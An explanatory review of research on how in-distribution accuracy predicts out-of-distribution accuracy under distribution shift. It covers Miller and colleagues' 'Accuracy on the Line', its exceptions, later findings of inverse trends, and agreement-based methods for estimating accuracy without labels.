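# Where John Miller's "Accuracy on the Line" breaks down, and what followed

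## What did the paper claim, and where did its authors see it fail?

Researchers usually test an image classifier on held-out images from the same source as its training data. Its accuracy on these images is called in-distribution (ID) accuracy. After deployment, the classifier is used on images from other sources, such as another hospital's microscope, a camera in another forest, or a satellite pass some years later. This change in the data is called a distribution shift, and accuracy on the new images, which is usually lower, is called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Since OOD data are often hard to get before deployment, developers would like to know how well ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy.

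Theoretical bounds available before 2021 limit the gap between a model's in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy by a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. When the distributions differ a lot, these bounds allow almost any OOD accuracy for a given ID accuracy. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues had also reported in 2020 that models with the same ID score can perform very differently on data from other distributions.

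In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations of them and their intermediate checkpoints. They plotted out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy against in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and on many distribution shifts the points fell close to one straight line.

The line is straight on the paper's probit scale, which converts each accuracy with the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, Φ⁻¹. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so the step from 95% to 99% is about as long as the step from 50% to 75%. Raw accuracies stop at 100%, which leaves a straight line little room near the top. The probit scale improves the fit more for some tasks than for others. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2022), which reprints the study, reports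 R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the fitted line explains, on both scales. For a task of estimating an object's position and orientation, R² rises from 0.94 on raw axes to 0.98 on probit axes, while for satellite images it is 0.98 on both.

The cleanest case is CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, paired with CIFAR-10.1, about 2,000 new photographs that other researchers collected by following the original procedure. A standard network's accuracy drops 8 to 9 percentage points from the first set to the second, yet R² across 1,060 models is 0.995. The satellite images come from FMoW, one of the datasets in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of realistic shifts. The ID images date from 2002 to 2013 and the OOD images from 2016 to 2018, and the OOD score is accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world, generally Africa.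 R² across 162 models is 0.984.

Old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests fall on the same lines as deep networks. Training a model longer, changing its settings or adding more data from the same source moves it along the line but not off it. OOD accuracy is predictably lower than in-distribution accuracy, so the lines do not follow the diagonal on which the two would be equal.

The exceptions were no secret: Miller and colleagues named two of them, Camelyon17 and some artificial image corruptions, in the abstract.

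### Camelyon17: tumour patches from a new hospital

Camelyon17 consists of microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. Koh and colleagues took 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, and cut them into small patches. The task is to decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data. The OOD test set comes from a hospital they picked because its patches looked the most distinctive, largely because of differences in staining.

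The models do not fall on a precise line here. Among those with 95% ID accuracy, Miller and colleagues found OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance on this task, to 95%. Accuracy at the new hospital varied even when Koh and colleagues trained one network ten times, changing only the random seed. It averaged 70.3% with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, while ID accuracy averaged 93.2%. They concluded that good models exist but that nobody can reliably identify them from the training and validation data alone.

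Miller and colleagues then tried several changes to see which would restore the line.

| Training procedure | R², single runs | R², averaged over ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Early stopping on ID data | not reported | 0.77 |
| Early stopping on a separate OOD hospital | not reported | 0.46 |
| ImageNet pretraining | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Colour jitter | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging over seeds barely changes the baseline, so chance alone does not explain the scatter between models, however much it affects any single run. Early stopping, which keeps the version of a model that did best on a validation set, helps a good deal when the validation data are ID but hardly at all when they come from another unseen hospital. The authors had no explanation for this.

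Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, nearly eliminates the correlation. But the drop in R² may be partly due to the pretrained models' ID accuracies, which are fairly high and span a narrower range than the baseline models'. A narrower range tends to lower R² by itself.

Colour jitter, which randomly alters the colours of the training patches to imitate the differences between hospitals, did best. It tightened the fit and raised average OOD accuracy. The authors cautioned that the models behind the 0.95 all have high ID accuracy, and that the trend might not hold for weaker ones. The method is also limited in practice, because it relied on someone already knowing that the shift was mostly in the stain.

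Two papers from 2026 still show this instability. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* reports that a standard network with 96.6% in-distribution accuracy scores 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals. In *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*, two existing methods that vary the stain during training reach 88.4% and 85.2% at the test hospital, but with standard deviations of about 7 points over five seeds. The paper's own method reaches 93.9% ± 1.6 points.

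The test set may be part of the problem. Its 85,054 patches come from only ten slides. Patches from one slide share the same tissue and stain, and neighbouring patches overlap, so a model that mishandles one slide can misclassify thousands of patches at once.

To test the effect of such repetition, Miller and colleagues built an artificial version with airplanes and cats from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, a second re-creation of the dataset. They picked some images from each class and generated randomly altered copies until they had 10,000 test images. The linear fit was very poor with only one or two originals per class and much better with 100 or 500, with R² rising from 0.66 to 0.94. Repetition in the training set did far less harm. R² was still 0.89 when 50,000 training images were generated from two originals per class.

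Near-duplicate test images are therefore a plausible cause of the scatter on Camelyon17, though the simulation cannot show how much of it they account for. They are unlikely to be the only cause, because colour jitter produced a decent fit on the same ten slides.

### iWildCam: a leak in the ID test

iWildCam contains photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras, and the task is to name the species, if there is one in the frame. The OOD test uses cameras that are absent from the training data. The score is macro F1, not accuracy: it combines precision and recall for each species and then averages over species, so that a rare animal counts as much as a common one. The standard network of Koh and colleagues scores 47.0 on ID data and 31.0 on new cameras.

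Version 1.0 of the dataset randomly divided the photographs from the training cameras between the training set and the ID test set. These cameras take photographs in bursts, so near-identical frames of the same animal in the same spot ended up in both sets, and a model could do well on the ID test partly by memorizing training photographs. When Miller and colleagues plotted pretrained models fine-tuned (trained further) on this version, the points formed a nearly vertical line because the ID scores were all high and close together while the OOD scores varied widely.

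Version 2.0 splits by date instead, and the correlation becomes far clearer. The OOD test works the same way in both versions, but ID accuracy is measured differently. The two sets of experiments also differed in image resolution, some training settings and the filtering of bad labels. The authors were confident that the split was the main cause, but they did not isolate its effect.

Camelyon17 has a similar weakness. Its ID test patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. Neighbouring patches overlap, so some tissue can appear in both sets. The airplane-and-cat simulation did not cover that case, because it repeated images within a training set or within a test set, but never across both.

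Even in version 2.0, the iWildCam models fit a line only loosely. R² is 0.881 for 66 pretrained models and 0.536 for 63 models trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues list both among their precise linear trends, but 0.536 is low for that description. They point to measurement error, since many species have ten or fewer test images, which makes the scores uncertain. With one training setting held fixed, the error bars of every architecture but one reach the fitted line. Some near-duplicates also remain in version 2.0, mostly empty frames from the same camera at the same time of day. It is hard to tell from these data whether the models trained from scratch depart from a line or are just badly measured.

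### Noise on CIFAR-10, and a model of why it breaks the line

The third exception is artificial, which makes it easier to analyze. CIFAR-10-C applies 19 corruptions, each at five strengths, to the CIFAR-10 test images. Synthetic fog gives a close linear fit, with an R² of 0.990. Isotropic Gaussian noise, which adds a separate random amount to every pixel, is one of the simplest corruptions to define but gives one of the worst fits, with an R² of 0.44.

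To explain the difference, Miller and colleagues studied a toy problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each class follows a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions with standard deviation σ in every direction, centred at μ for class +1 and −μ for class −1. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)), where the bracketed quantity is the distance from a class's centre to the decision boundary, in standard deviations.

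The shift changes the centre from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length one, and changes the spread from σ to γσ. Putting the new values into the accuracy formula gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second varies between classifiers, but the theorem shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its size is at most (β/γσ) · √(2 log(2/δ) / d). This term shrinks as d grows because, in high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. The authors simulated the case d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ ≈ 0.032. With these values, the 95% bound is about 0.14 on the probit scale, so a classifier with 84.1% ID accuracy should score about 75.8% on the shifted data, give or take roughly four points.

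All this depends on Δ being unrelated to θ. A classifier trained only on ID data meets that condition, because the training data carry no information about Δ. An adversary who has seen the classifier can choose Δ to work against it, and the harmful term, typically around 0.003 before the multiplier, can then become as large as 1. In the paper's simulation, an adversarial shift of 0.03 was enough to break the trend. The trend also breaks for real networks under a standard adversarial attack. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers keep 0 to 10% accuracy, while specially trained ones with 91% accuracy without the attack keep about 65%. Pretraining on other data can also carry information about Δ, but this information helps the model.

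Gaussian noise also breaks the line, even without an adversary. Suppose the cloud has covariance Σ, wide in some directions and thin in others. The probit of a classifier's accuracy is then θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ). Adding equal noise in every direction increases the variance by a larger proportion in the thin directions than in the wide ones, so how much accuracy a classifier loses depends on which directions it uses.

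In a made-up example, two independent features have means 1 and 0.1 and variances 1 and 0.01. One classifier uses only the first feature and another only the second. Each mean is one standard deviation from the boundary, so both classifiers score 84.1% on ID data. Adding noise of variance 1 to each feature raises the variances to 2 and 1.01. The first classifier's accuracy falls to 76.0% and the second's to 54.0%, which is barely better than guessing, so two models with the same ID accuracy end up 22 points apart. If the shift doubles both variances instead, both classifiers fall to 76.0% and the linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy holds.

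In general, all classifiers fall on a single line only if the new covariance is a multiple of the old one. Under the model, penalising large weights should also help against plain noise, because a classifier needs a weight ten times as large on the second feature to get the same output from it. The authors' simulation supports this.

They tested the idea on real images by adding noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 data, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93 for the same collection of models. This is good evidence that covariance matters for this corruption, but it is not a theory of which shifts give lines. They could not use covariance to explain why fog or CIFAR-10.2 gives such a straight line, or why the same corruptions give straighter lines on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The toy problem also has no mislabelled examples. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues later showed in *Accuracy on the wrong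 line* (2024) that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can turn the correlation negative.

### The conjecture

To the question whether all distribution shifts have linear trends, Miller and colleagues answered with a plain "No". What they did conjecture is narrower. For particular shifts, such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, ImageNet to its re-creation ImageNet-V2, or the FMoW satellite images, OOD accuracy should lie within one percentage point of

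Φ(slope · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset)

for every model trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM) on the ID data. ERM is ordinary training, which makes the average error on the training examples as small as possible.

The claim is restricted to ERM because other models can depart from the trend. ImageNet models that classify CIFAR-10 pictures without any training on them follow a different line. It is also easy to build an exception by taking a good classifier and replacing its answer with a random guess on a fixed share of the images. As that share grows, the two accuracies move along a straight line on the raw scale, which is a curve on the probit scale, and the mixtures land above the trend. Such a model has no practical use, since it is less accurate than the original classifier on both kinds of data. The authors thought it plausible that the trend holds for all "useful" models trained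 only on ID data, but found no satisfactory definition of "useful".

Miller and his coauthors considered their experiments evidence for the conjecture, not proof, and left open which other pairs of datasets would satisfy it. A year later, Miller suspected the answer lay in the benchmark datasets themselves and doubted that new algorithms alone would remove the drop in accuracy.

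## Can better in-distribution accuracy go with worse accuracy elsewhere?

On Camelyon17 and the noisy CIFAR-10 images, ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy poorly. A negative correlation would be worse than a weak one, because a developer who picked the model with the best ID accuracy would then tend to pick one that does badly after deployment.

Florian Wenzel and colleagues "did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness" in *Assaying Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022). They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet and evaluated them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, varying the architecture, the data augmentation and other choices. On some pairs the models formed a rising line, as when they were trained on clip art and tested on sketches. Models trained on sketches and tested on photographs formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracies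 and very different OOD accuracies. Models trained on infographics and tested on quick drawings formed a horizontal line, with low OOD accuracy whatever the ID accuracy. Other pairs had no clear trend. The paper advised practitioners who wanted better OOD accuracy to concentrate on reducing ID error.

The usual explanation for a vertical line is underspecification. Several cues in the training data predict the label about equally well, so training does not determine which of them a model will use, and only some of them still work on the new data. A falling line needs a different cause, which Damien Teney and colleagues call misspecification. In this case, the cue that gives the best ID accuracy, called a spurious feature, lowers accuracy on the new data.

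Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels. The animal's shape gives the right answer on 85% of images in any dataset, and the background (grass or sand) gives it on 90% of ID images. A model that follows the background on a share p of images and the shape on the rest has an ID accuracy of 85 + 5p percent. If the backgrounds are swapped in the new data, so that they are right only 10% of the time, OOD accuracy is 85 − 75p percent. Raising p from 0 to 0.2 then raises ID accuracy by one point and lowers OOD accuracy by 15 points. OOD accuracy can fall even without a reversal. If the background is still right on 80% of the new images, OOD accuracy is 85 − 5p percent. But if it is right on 88%, both accuracies rise as the model relies more on the background.

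### A trade-off on Camelyon17

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues reported trends of out-of-distribution accuracy falling as in-distribution accuracy rose on Camelyon17, the tumour dataset where Miller and colleagues had found scatter. They took ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained with different random seeds. In each network, they froze everything except the last layer, a linear classifier, and retrained that layer from ten new seeds for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 ordinary models.

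They also trained 24,000 classifiers in groups of 24, penalizing similarity within each group. For each pair in a group, the training loss included the dot product of the two classifiers' gradients with respect to the frozen features, summed over the training images. A gradient measures how sensitive a classifier's output is to each feature, so the penalty pushes the classifiers in a group to rely on different features.

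Among the ordinary models, nearly all ten networks gained ID accuracy and lost OOD accuracy with further training. The 24,000 diverse models covered a much wider range. In the clearest plots, their OOD accuracy first rises with ID accuracy and then falls, so the best model for the new hospital is not the best on the ID test.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such trends because they sampled too narrow a set of models. Different architectures often learn similar features, and researchers tend to compare only fully trained models or to discard those with less than the best ID accuracy. To demonstrate the effect, Teney and colleagues plotted only their ordinary models retrained for ten epochs, with all ten networks on one plot. The falling trends disappeared, leaving a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had found.

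The point about method is fair, but the effect among ordinary models is small. In the enlarged plots for each network, ID accuracies span only about two points, usually between 96% and 98%. OOD accuracies at the validation hospital also vary by about two points within each network, but by as much as eight between the ten networks. For a developer, the choice of network would matter far more than the number of epochs.

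The wide, obvious trade-off depends on the 24,000 unusual models, whose training settings the authors chose for the wide range of ID accuracies they gave. Miller and colleagues restricted their conjecture to ordinary training and to particular shifts, which did not include Camelyon17, so the result does not refute it. It does show that ID accuracy can be the wrong criterion for choosing between models. The trade-off can also be avoided. The authors who reported it acknowledge that methods that add knowledge about the task do better on both kinds of data than any of their models.

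They also tested five more datasets with standard training methods, without the diversity penalty, and plotted every epoch of ten runs per method. They count four of the five as showing inverse trends, but the four are not equally convincing:

- **Preprint abstracts**, which a language model sorts by subject, give the clearest natural example. Models that do better on papers from the training period do worse on papers from another period, both within and across training methods.
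- **Waterbirds** is an artificial dataset whose designers reversed the link between birds and backgrounds in the test data, so a falling trend is no surprise.
- **CivilComments**, a collection of online comments to classify as toxic or not, shows a pronounced trade-off when the whole network is fine-tuned but hardly any when only the last layer is. The comparison is between average accuracy and accuracy on the worst-performing group.
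- **Yearbook portraits** from different periods show a mostly rising trend, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.

On the fifth dataset, hospital readmissions, in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance mostly rose together. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how common inverse trends are.

### When models memorize wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues identified a way for ordinary training to make out-of-distribution accuracy fall as in-distribution accuracy rises. In their theory, inputs have signal features, which determine the true label, and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. The shift changes only the nuisance features, so it would not affect a classifier that ignored them. But a classifier that has to fit wrong labels cannot do so from the signal alone, so it uses the nuisance features to memorize those labels.

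Their bound is for a linear classifier that gives weight to K nuisance features, under three conditions:

- The weights on these features all have sizes between τ and M.
- The shift pushes against the classifier on average. If wᵢ is the weight on nuisance feature i and νᵢ is the average shift in that feature, then −Σwᵢνᵢ / Σ|wᵢ| is at least γ, a positive number.
- No point in the positive class, as the classifier assigns it, has a score above τγK. (The score is the weighted sum of the features, and its sign decides the class.)

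Let C be the highest score among these points, and let σ bound the random spread of the shift in each feature, with the features shifting independently. The probability that the shift flips such a point to the other class is then at least

1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = K(τγ − C/K)² / (2σ²M²)

The shift lowers the score by at least τγK on average, while the random part grows only with √K. With τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 5, the bound guarantees nothing at K = 10. At K = 20 it guarantees that at least 46% of shifts flip the point, and at K = 50 at least 98%.

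More training data can lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy when some labels are wrong, because at a fixed error rate, a larger training set has more wrong labels for the model to memorize. In simulations with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, larger training sets always raised in-distribution accuracy, but they lowered OOD accuracy when the labels were noisy.

This theory differs from the toy model of Miller and colleagues in its second condition. In the toy model, the shift points in a random direction, so it is almost perpendicular to the classifier's weights. Sanyal and colleagues consider exact perpendicularity unlikely and write that slight misalignment is enough for their result. In their simulations, though, the correlation turned negative only when the shift was within about 45 degrees of the direction most harmful to the classifier. Closer to 90 degrees, the correlation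 was positive again.

They tested the idea on satellite images from FMoW, where Miller and colleagues had found one of their straightest lines. They used a version with an artificial link between region and label, randomly replaced labels with probability 0.5, and trained more than 400 models. Among models that fitted every noisy training label, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower accuracy elsewhere. The trend was positive with clean labels. It was also positive, though looser, when early stopping, stronger regularization or narrower networks kept models from fitting all the noisy labels. A test on coloured handwritten digits also showed a positive trend at low noise and a negative one at high noise.

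The real-image experiments needed a spurious feature, many wrong labels and complete memorization at once. Their label noise rate of 50% is extreme, so the experiments show that the mechanism can operate in real networks, but not that it is common.

### Test examples on which better models do worse

Out-of-distribution accuracy can also rise with ID accuracy across a whole test set but fall on parts of it. Gal Kaplun and colleagues had already found a set of CIFAR-type images, CIFAR-10-Neg, on which classifiers with better ID accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such subsets systematically in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*.

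Their method, OODSelect, starts from a table of which models classify which OOD examples correctly. It then searches for the subset of a given size that minimizes the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, both on the probit scale. Because there are too many subsets to try one by one, OODSelect gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty that keeps their sum near the chosen size.

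The strongest examples came from chest X-rays. The researchers trained 1,800 models on four collections to decide whether an image shows any abnormality, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across models, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 on the full test set but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000 images (77%). Their detailed results give a weaker correlation of −0.46 ± 0.14 (standard error) for a subset of that size.

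To address the objection that a search for negative correlations is bound to find some, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples using 60% of the models, tuned the method on another 20% and measured the correlation on the remaining 20%. They also compared each subset with subsets of the same size containing either random examples or the examples that models most often misclassify. The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column gives the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models and is less sensitive to a few extreme ones.

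| OOD test set | Examples selected | Full set | Selected | Random | Most misclassified | Selected, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 25,000 of 52,823 | 0.98 | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 | 0.99 | −0.54 | 0.99 | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
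| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 1,500 of 6,122 | 0.89 | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 800 of 2,656 | 0.95 | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| PACS (sketches) | 250 of 3,929 | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

The evidence is strong for chest X-rays and CivilComments. On the selected examples, the trend is negative by both measures in models that were not used in the selection. Random examples and difficult examples do not show the same trend. For chest X-rays, the correlation reaches −0.99 on a smaller subset of 30,000 images. It also stayed negative, though weaker, when the researchers used some architecture families to select the X-rays and tested other families on them.

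The other rows are less convincing. On Terra Incognita and VLCS, the most misclassified images also give negative correlations, and the standard errors are too large to distinguish these clearly from the correlations on the selected images. On PACS and at Camelyon17's hospital 5, the rank correlation is positive, so a few extreme models may be producing the negative result. However, a smaller subset of 15,000 patches from hospital 5 gives a negative correlation by both measures. The authors write that their conclusions hold under rank correlation, but this is not true of the two rows where it is positive.

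The size of a subset with a falling trend can also be misleading, because the subset may contain many images that all models get right or all get wrong. These images change every model's accuracy in the same way and have almost no effect on the correlation. The correlation also doesn't measure how steep the fall is. The full X-ray set can have a rising trend on the raw accuracy scale only if the trend on the 16,433 images left out rises more than three times as steeply as the trend on the selected images falls.

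It is less clear what the selected examples have in common. The X-ray subset differs from the full set in patients' sex and race, and in how often certain conditions of the lung lining and support devices appear. The share of images without a finding is almost the same, so OODSelect did not simply pick one class. For the other image datasets, the researchers asked AI models to describe the differences, but the descriptions were neither consistent nor robust. Vision-language models that classify the images zero-shot, without training on the task's data, still show strong positive correlations on the selected examples. The reversal therefore seems to depend on what models learn from these particular training sets, though the researchers warn against taking the zero-shot result as evidence that vision-language models are robust.

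Salaudeen and colleagues count any correlation above 0.3 as accuracy on the line, a much looser standard than Miller and colleagues used. The Camelyon17 baseline had an R² of 0.40, or a correlation of about 0.63. That would meet the looser standard, but Miller and colleagues presented it as a failure of the trend. The correlations of 0.99 and 0.80 in the table do not contradict their result, because neither hospital's set matches the 85,054 patches of the original test.

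Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of pooling unlike examples. In the conference version, they wrote that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better.

### Why lines form at all

Falling trends like these depend on cases where a weaker model is right and a stronger one is wrong, which an earlier explanation of the line assumes to be rare. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) compared 66 ImageNet models and found such cases on fewer than 9% of images for every pair, and on fewer than 5% for about three quarters of the pairs. They proved that accuracies must lie close to a line if such cases never occur on the ID data and the shift does not much change how often any three models are right or wrong in each combination.

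A small shift alone doesn't guarantee that accuracies stay close to a line, and neither does having each model be correct wherever the weaker ones are. Suppose three models meet the second condition and have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. If the images that only the two better models get right become four times as common, the OOD accuracies can be 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points above the line between the other two. In another example with the same ID accuracies, the shift is no larger than the one between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but the models make their mistakes independently. The OOD accuracies are then 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, so the 70% model falls behind the 60% one.

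OODSelect can find a falling trend only if weaker models get some OOD examples right that stronger ones get wrong, but a few such examples can be enough. Suppose two models score 70% and 80%, with only the weaker one correct on 5% of the images and only the stronger one correct on 15%. If we remove 11% of the test set, all of it images that only the stronger model gets right, the weaker model is ahead on the remaining 89%. A large subset that reverses the order of two models is therefore not surprising. The X-ray and CivilComments results are more informative because the same examples reverse the trend across many models that OODSelect did not use to select them.

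The two findings are compatible because the line describes average accuracy over a test set. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can fit the line and still do worse on a recognizable kind of patient or comment. The average would be misleading for a hospital that mostly treats such patients.

### Do benchmarks with a line test the right thing?

Researchers use domain generalization benchmarks to compare methods meant to stop models relying on spurious features, yet ordinary training often gets the best OOD accuracy on them. Earlier in 2025, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, had attributed this to the test data, where the spurious features remain useful enough that relying on them does no harm. The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose such reliance, and shows that accuracy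 on the line disappears when these conditions hold. A 2024 workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, explains more simply that the link between the spurious feature and the label must reverse or become sufficiently weak in the new data. The cow-and-camel model fits this, since its trend fell when the background was right on 80% of new images but rose when it was right on 88%.

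Sanmi Koyejo, a co-author of both papers, gives a medical example in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). A model trained to detect collapsed lungs used chest tubes as a cue, but doctors insert these tubes after diagnosis. At a second hospital where treated patients also have tubes, the model could score well and fit the accuracy-on-the-line trend, yet miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

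Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the leading datasets they examined still show accuracy on the line, and recommend benchmarks without it. They suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the link between a cue and the label.

This is persuasive if the aim is to test resistance to spurious features. Other benchmarks can still be useful. If a dataset represents the hospitals where a model will be used, the model's accuracy on it is worth knowing even if the line holds. The absence of a line is also weak evidence that a benchmark tests for spurious features, because near-duplicate images or plain Gaussian noise can ruin the fit too. Anyone choosing benchmarks this way would need to rule out such causes first.

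A good linear fit can also mislead. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained models on California census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on other parts of the United States. When they converted the records to text and used a language model's numerical representations of that text as inputs, many models collapsed, giving everyone the same answer. In one test on Puerto Rico, 61.58% of the training configurations collapsed in both California and Puerto Rico. Their overlapping points raised R², although the remaining models showed no linear relationship. The collapsed models looked among the most accurate because most people in the Puerto Rican data earned less than $50,000.

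## Can unlabelled data show whether the line holds?

All of these studies used labelled OOD data, which developers seldom have. A hospital considering a tumour classifier may have thousands of slides, but it would have to pay pathologists to label them before it could plot OOD accuracy. If it had enough labels to draw the line, it could measure the classifier's accuracy directly and would not need the line.

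*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proposed using agreement instead. Agreement is the share of inputs on which two models give the same prediction, so computing it requires no labels. Each pair of models gives one point on a plot of OOD agreement against ID agreement, again on the probit scale.

They compared agreement with accuracy on more than 20 shifts. For most of the eight main ones they used at least 150 networks from the collection of Miller and colleagues, and for ImageNet-V2 they used 50 other pretrained networks. They found three regularities:

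- When the accuracies fit a line closely (R² of at least 0.95), the agreements do too.
- In these cases, the two lines have almost the same slope and offset.
- When the accuracies fit a line poorly (R² of 0.75 or less), so do the agreements.

| Shift | Accuracy: slope, offset | Agreement: slope, offset | Accuracy R² | Agreement R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.857, −0.205 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
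| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.972, −0.274 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.834, −0.228 | 0.870, −0.239 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 0.762, −0.289 | 0.766, −0.266 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| FMoW | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.263 | 0.226 |
| iWildCam | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.738 | 0.424 |

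To test whether the slopes differ, Baek and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of ten models for each shift and computed the difference in slope for each subset. Among the six shifts with a strong trend, only CIFAR-10.2 showed a significant difference. But subsets of ten give wide intervals. The interval for fog runs from −0.077 to 0.053, so the test could have missed a gap there as large as the one on CIFAR-10.2 (0.071).

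There is no obvious reason for the lines to match, because two models that are each right on 90% of images can agree on anything from 80% to 100% of them, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. The match also seemed to be specific to neural networks. For random forests, nearest neighbours and linear models on foggy CIFAR-10 images, the agreement line has a different slope and offset from the accuracy line.

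### From agreement to an accuracy estimate

If the two lines match, a developer can use the agreement line to estimate OOD accuracy. The simpler of the paper's two algorithms, ALine-S, works as follows:

1. Measure each model's ID accuracy on labelled ID data.
2. Compute the agreement of every pair of models on the ID data and on the unlabelled OOD data.
3. Fit a line to the agreements on the probit scale, which gives a slope a and an offset b.
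4. Estimate each model's OOD accuracy as Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b).

For an FMoW model with 60% ID accuracy (0.253 on the probit scale), the agreement line gives 0.954 × 0.253 − 0.121 = 0.121, or 54.8% OOD accuracy. The accuracy line, which the developer cannot fit without OOD labels, gives 53.1%. Nearly all of the 1.7-point error comes from the difference in offset between the two lines. On CIFAR-10.2 the slopes differ too. For a model with 90% ID accuracy, the agreement line gives 80.2% OOD accuracy and the accuracy line gives 75.7%.

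ALine-D also uses how far each pair of models lies from the agreement line. For models h and h′, it sets up the equation

½[Φ⁻¹(OOD acc. of h) + Φ⁻¹(OOD acc. of h′)] = Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + a · (½[Φ⁻¹(ID acc. of h) + Φ⁻¹(ID acc. of h′)] − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement))

Every term on the right is known. Three models give three equations with three unknowns. With more models, the algorithm fits the estimates to all the equations by least squares. In effect, it starts from the ALine-S estimates and lowers them for pairs that agree less on the OOD data than the line predicts. Suppose two FMoW models with 60% ID accuracy agree on 65% of the ID images. The line predicts 59.7% agreement on the OOD images. If they agree on only 58%, the equation lowers their average estimate from 54.8% to 53.0%.

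Baek and colleagues compared both algorithms with several earlier methods. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of these, average thresholded confidence (ATC). ATC sets a confidence threshold so that the share of ID examples above it equals the model's ID accuracy. It then estimates OOD accuracy as the share of OOD examples above the same threshold. Another method uses the model's average confidence as the estimate. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

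| Shift | ALine-S | ALine-D | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 4.51 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 8.23 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.08 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 66.2 |
| FMoW | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.89 |
| Camelyon17 | 8.31 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.30 |
| iWildCam | 6.01 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 4.46 |

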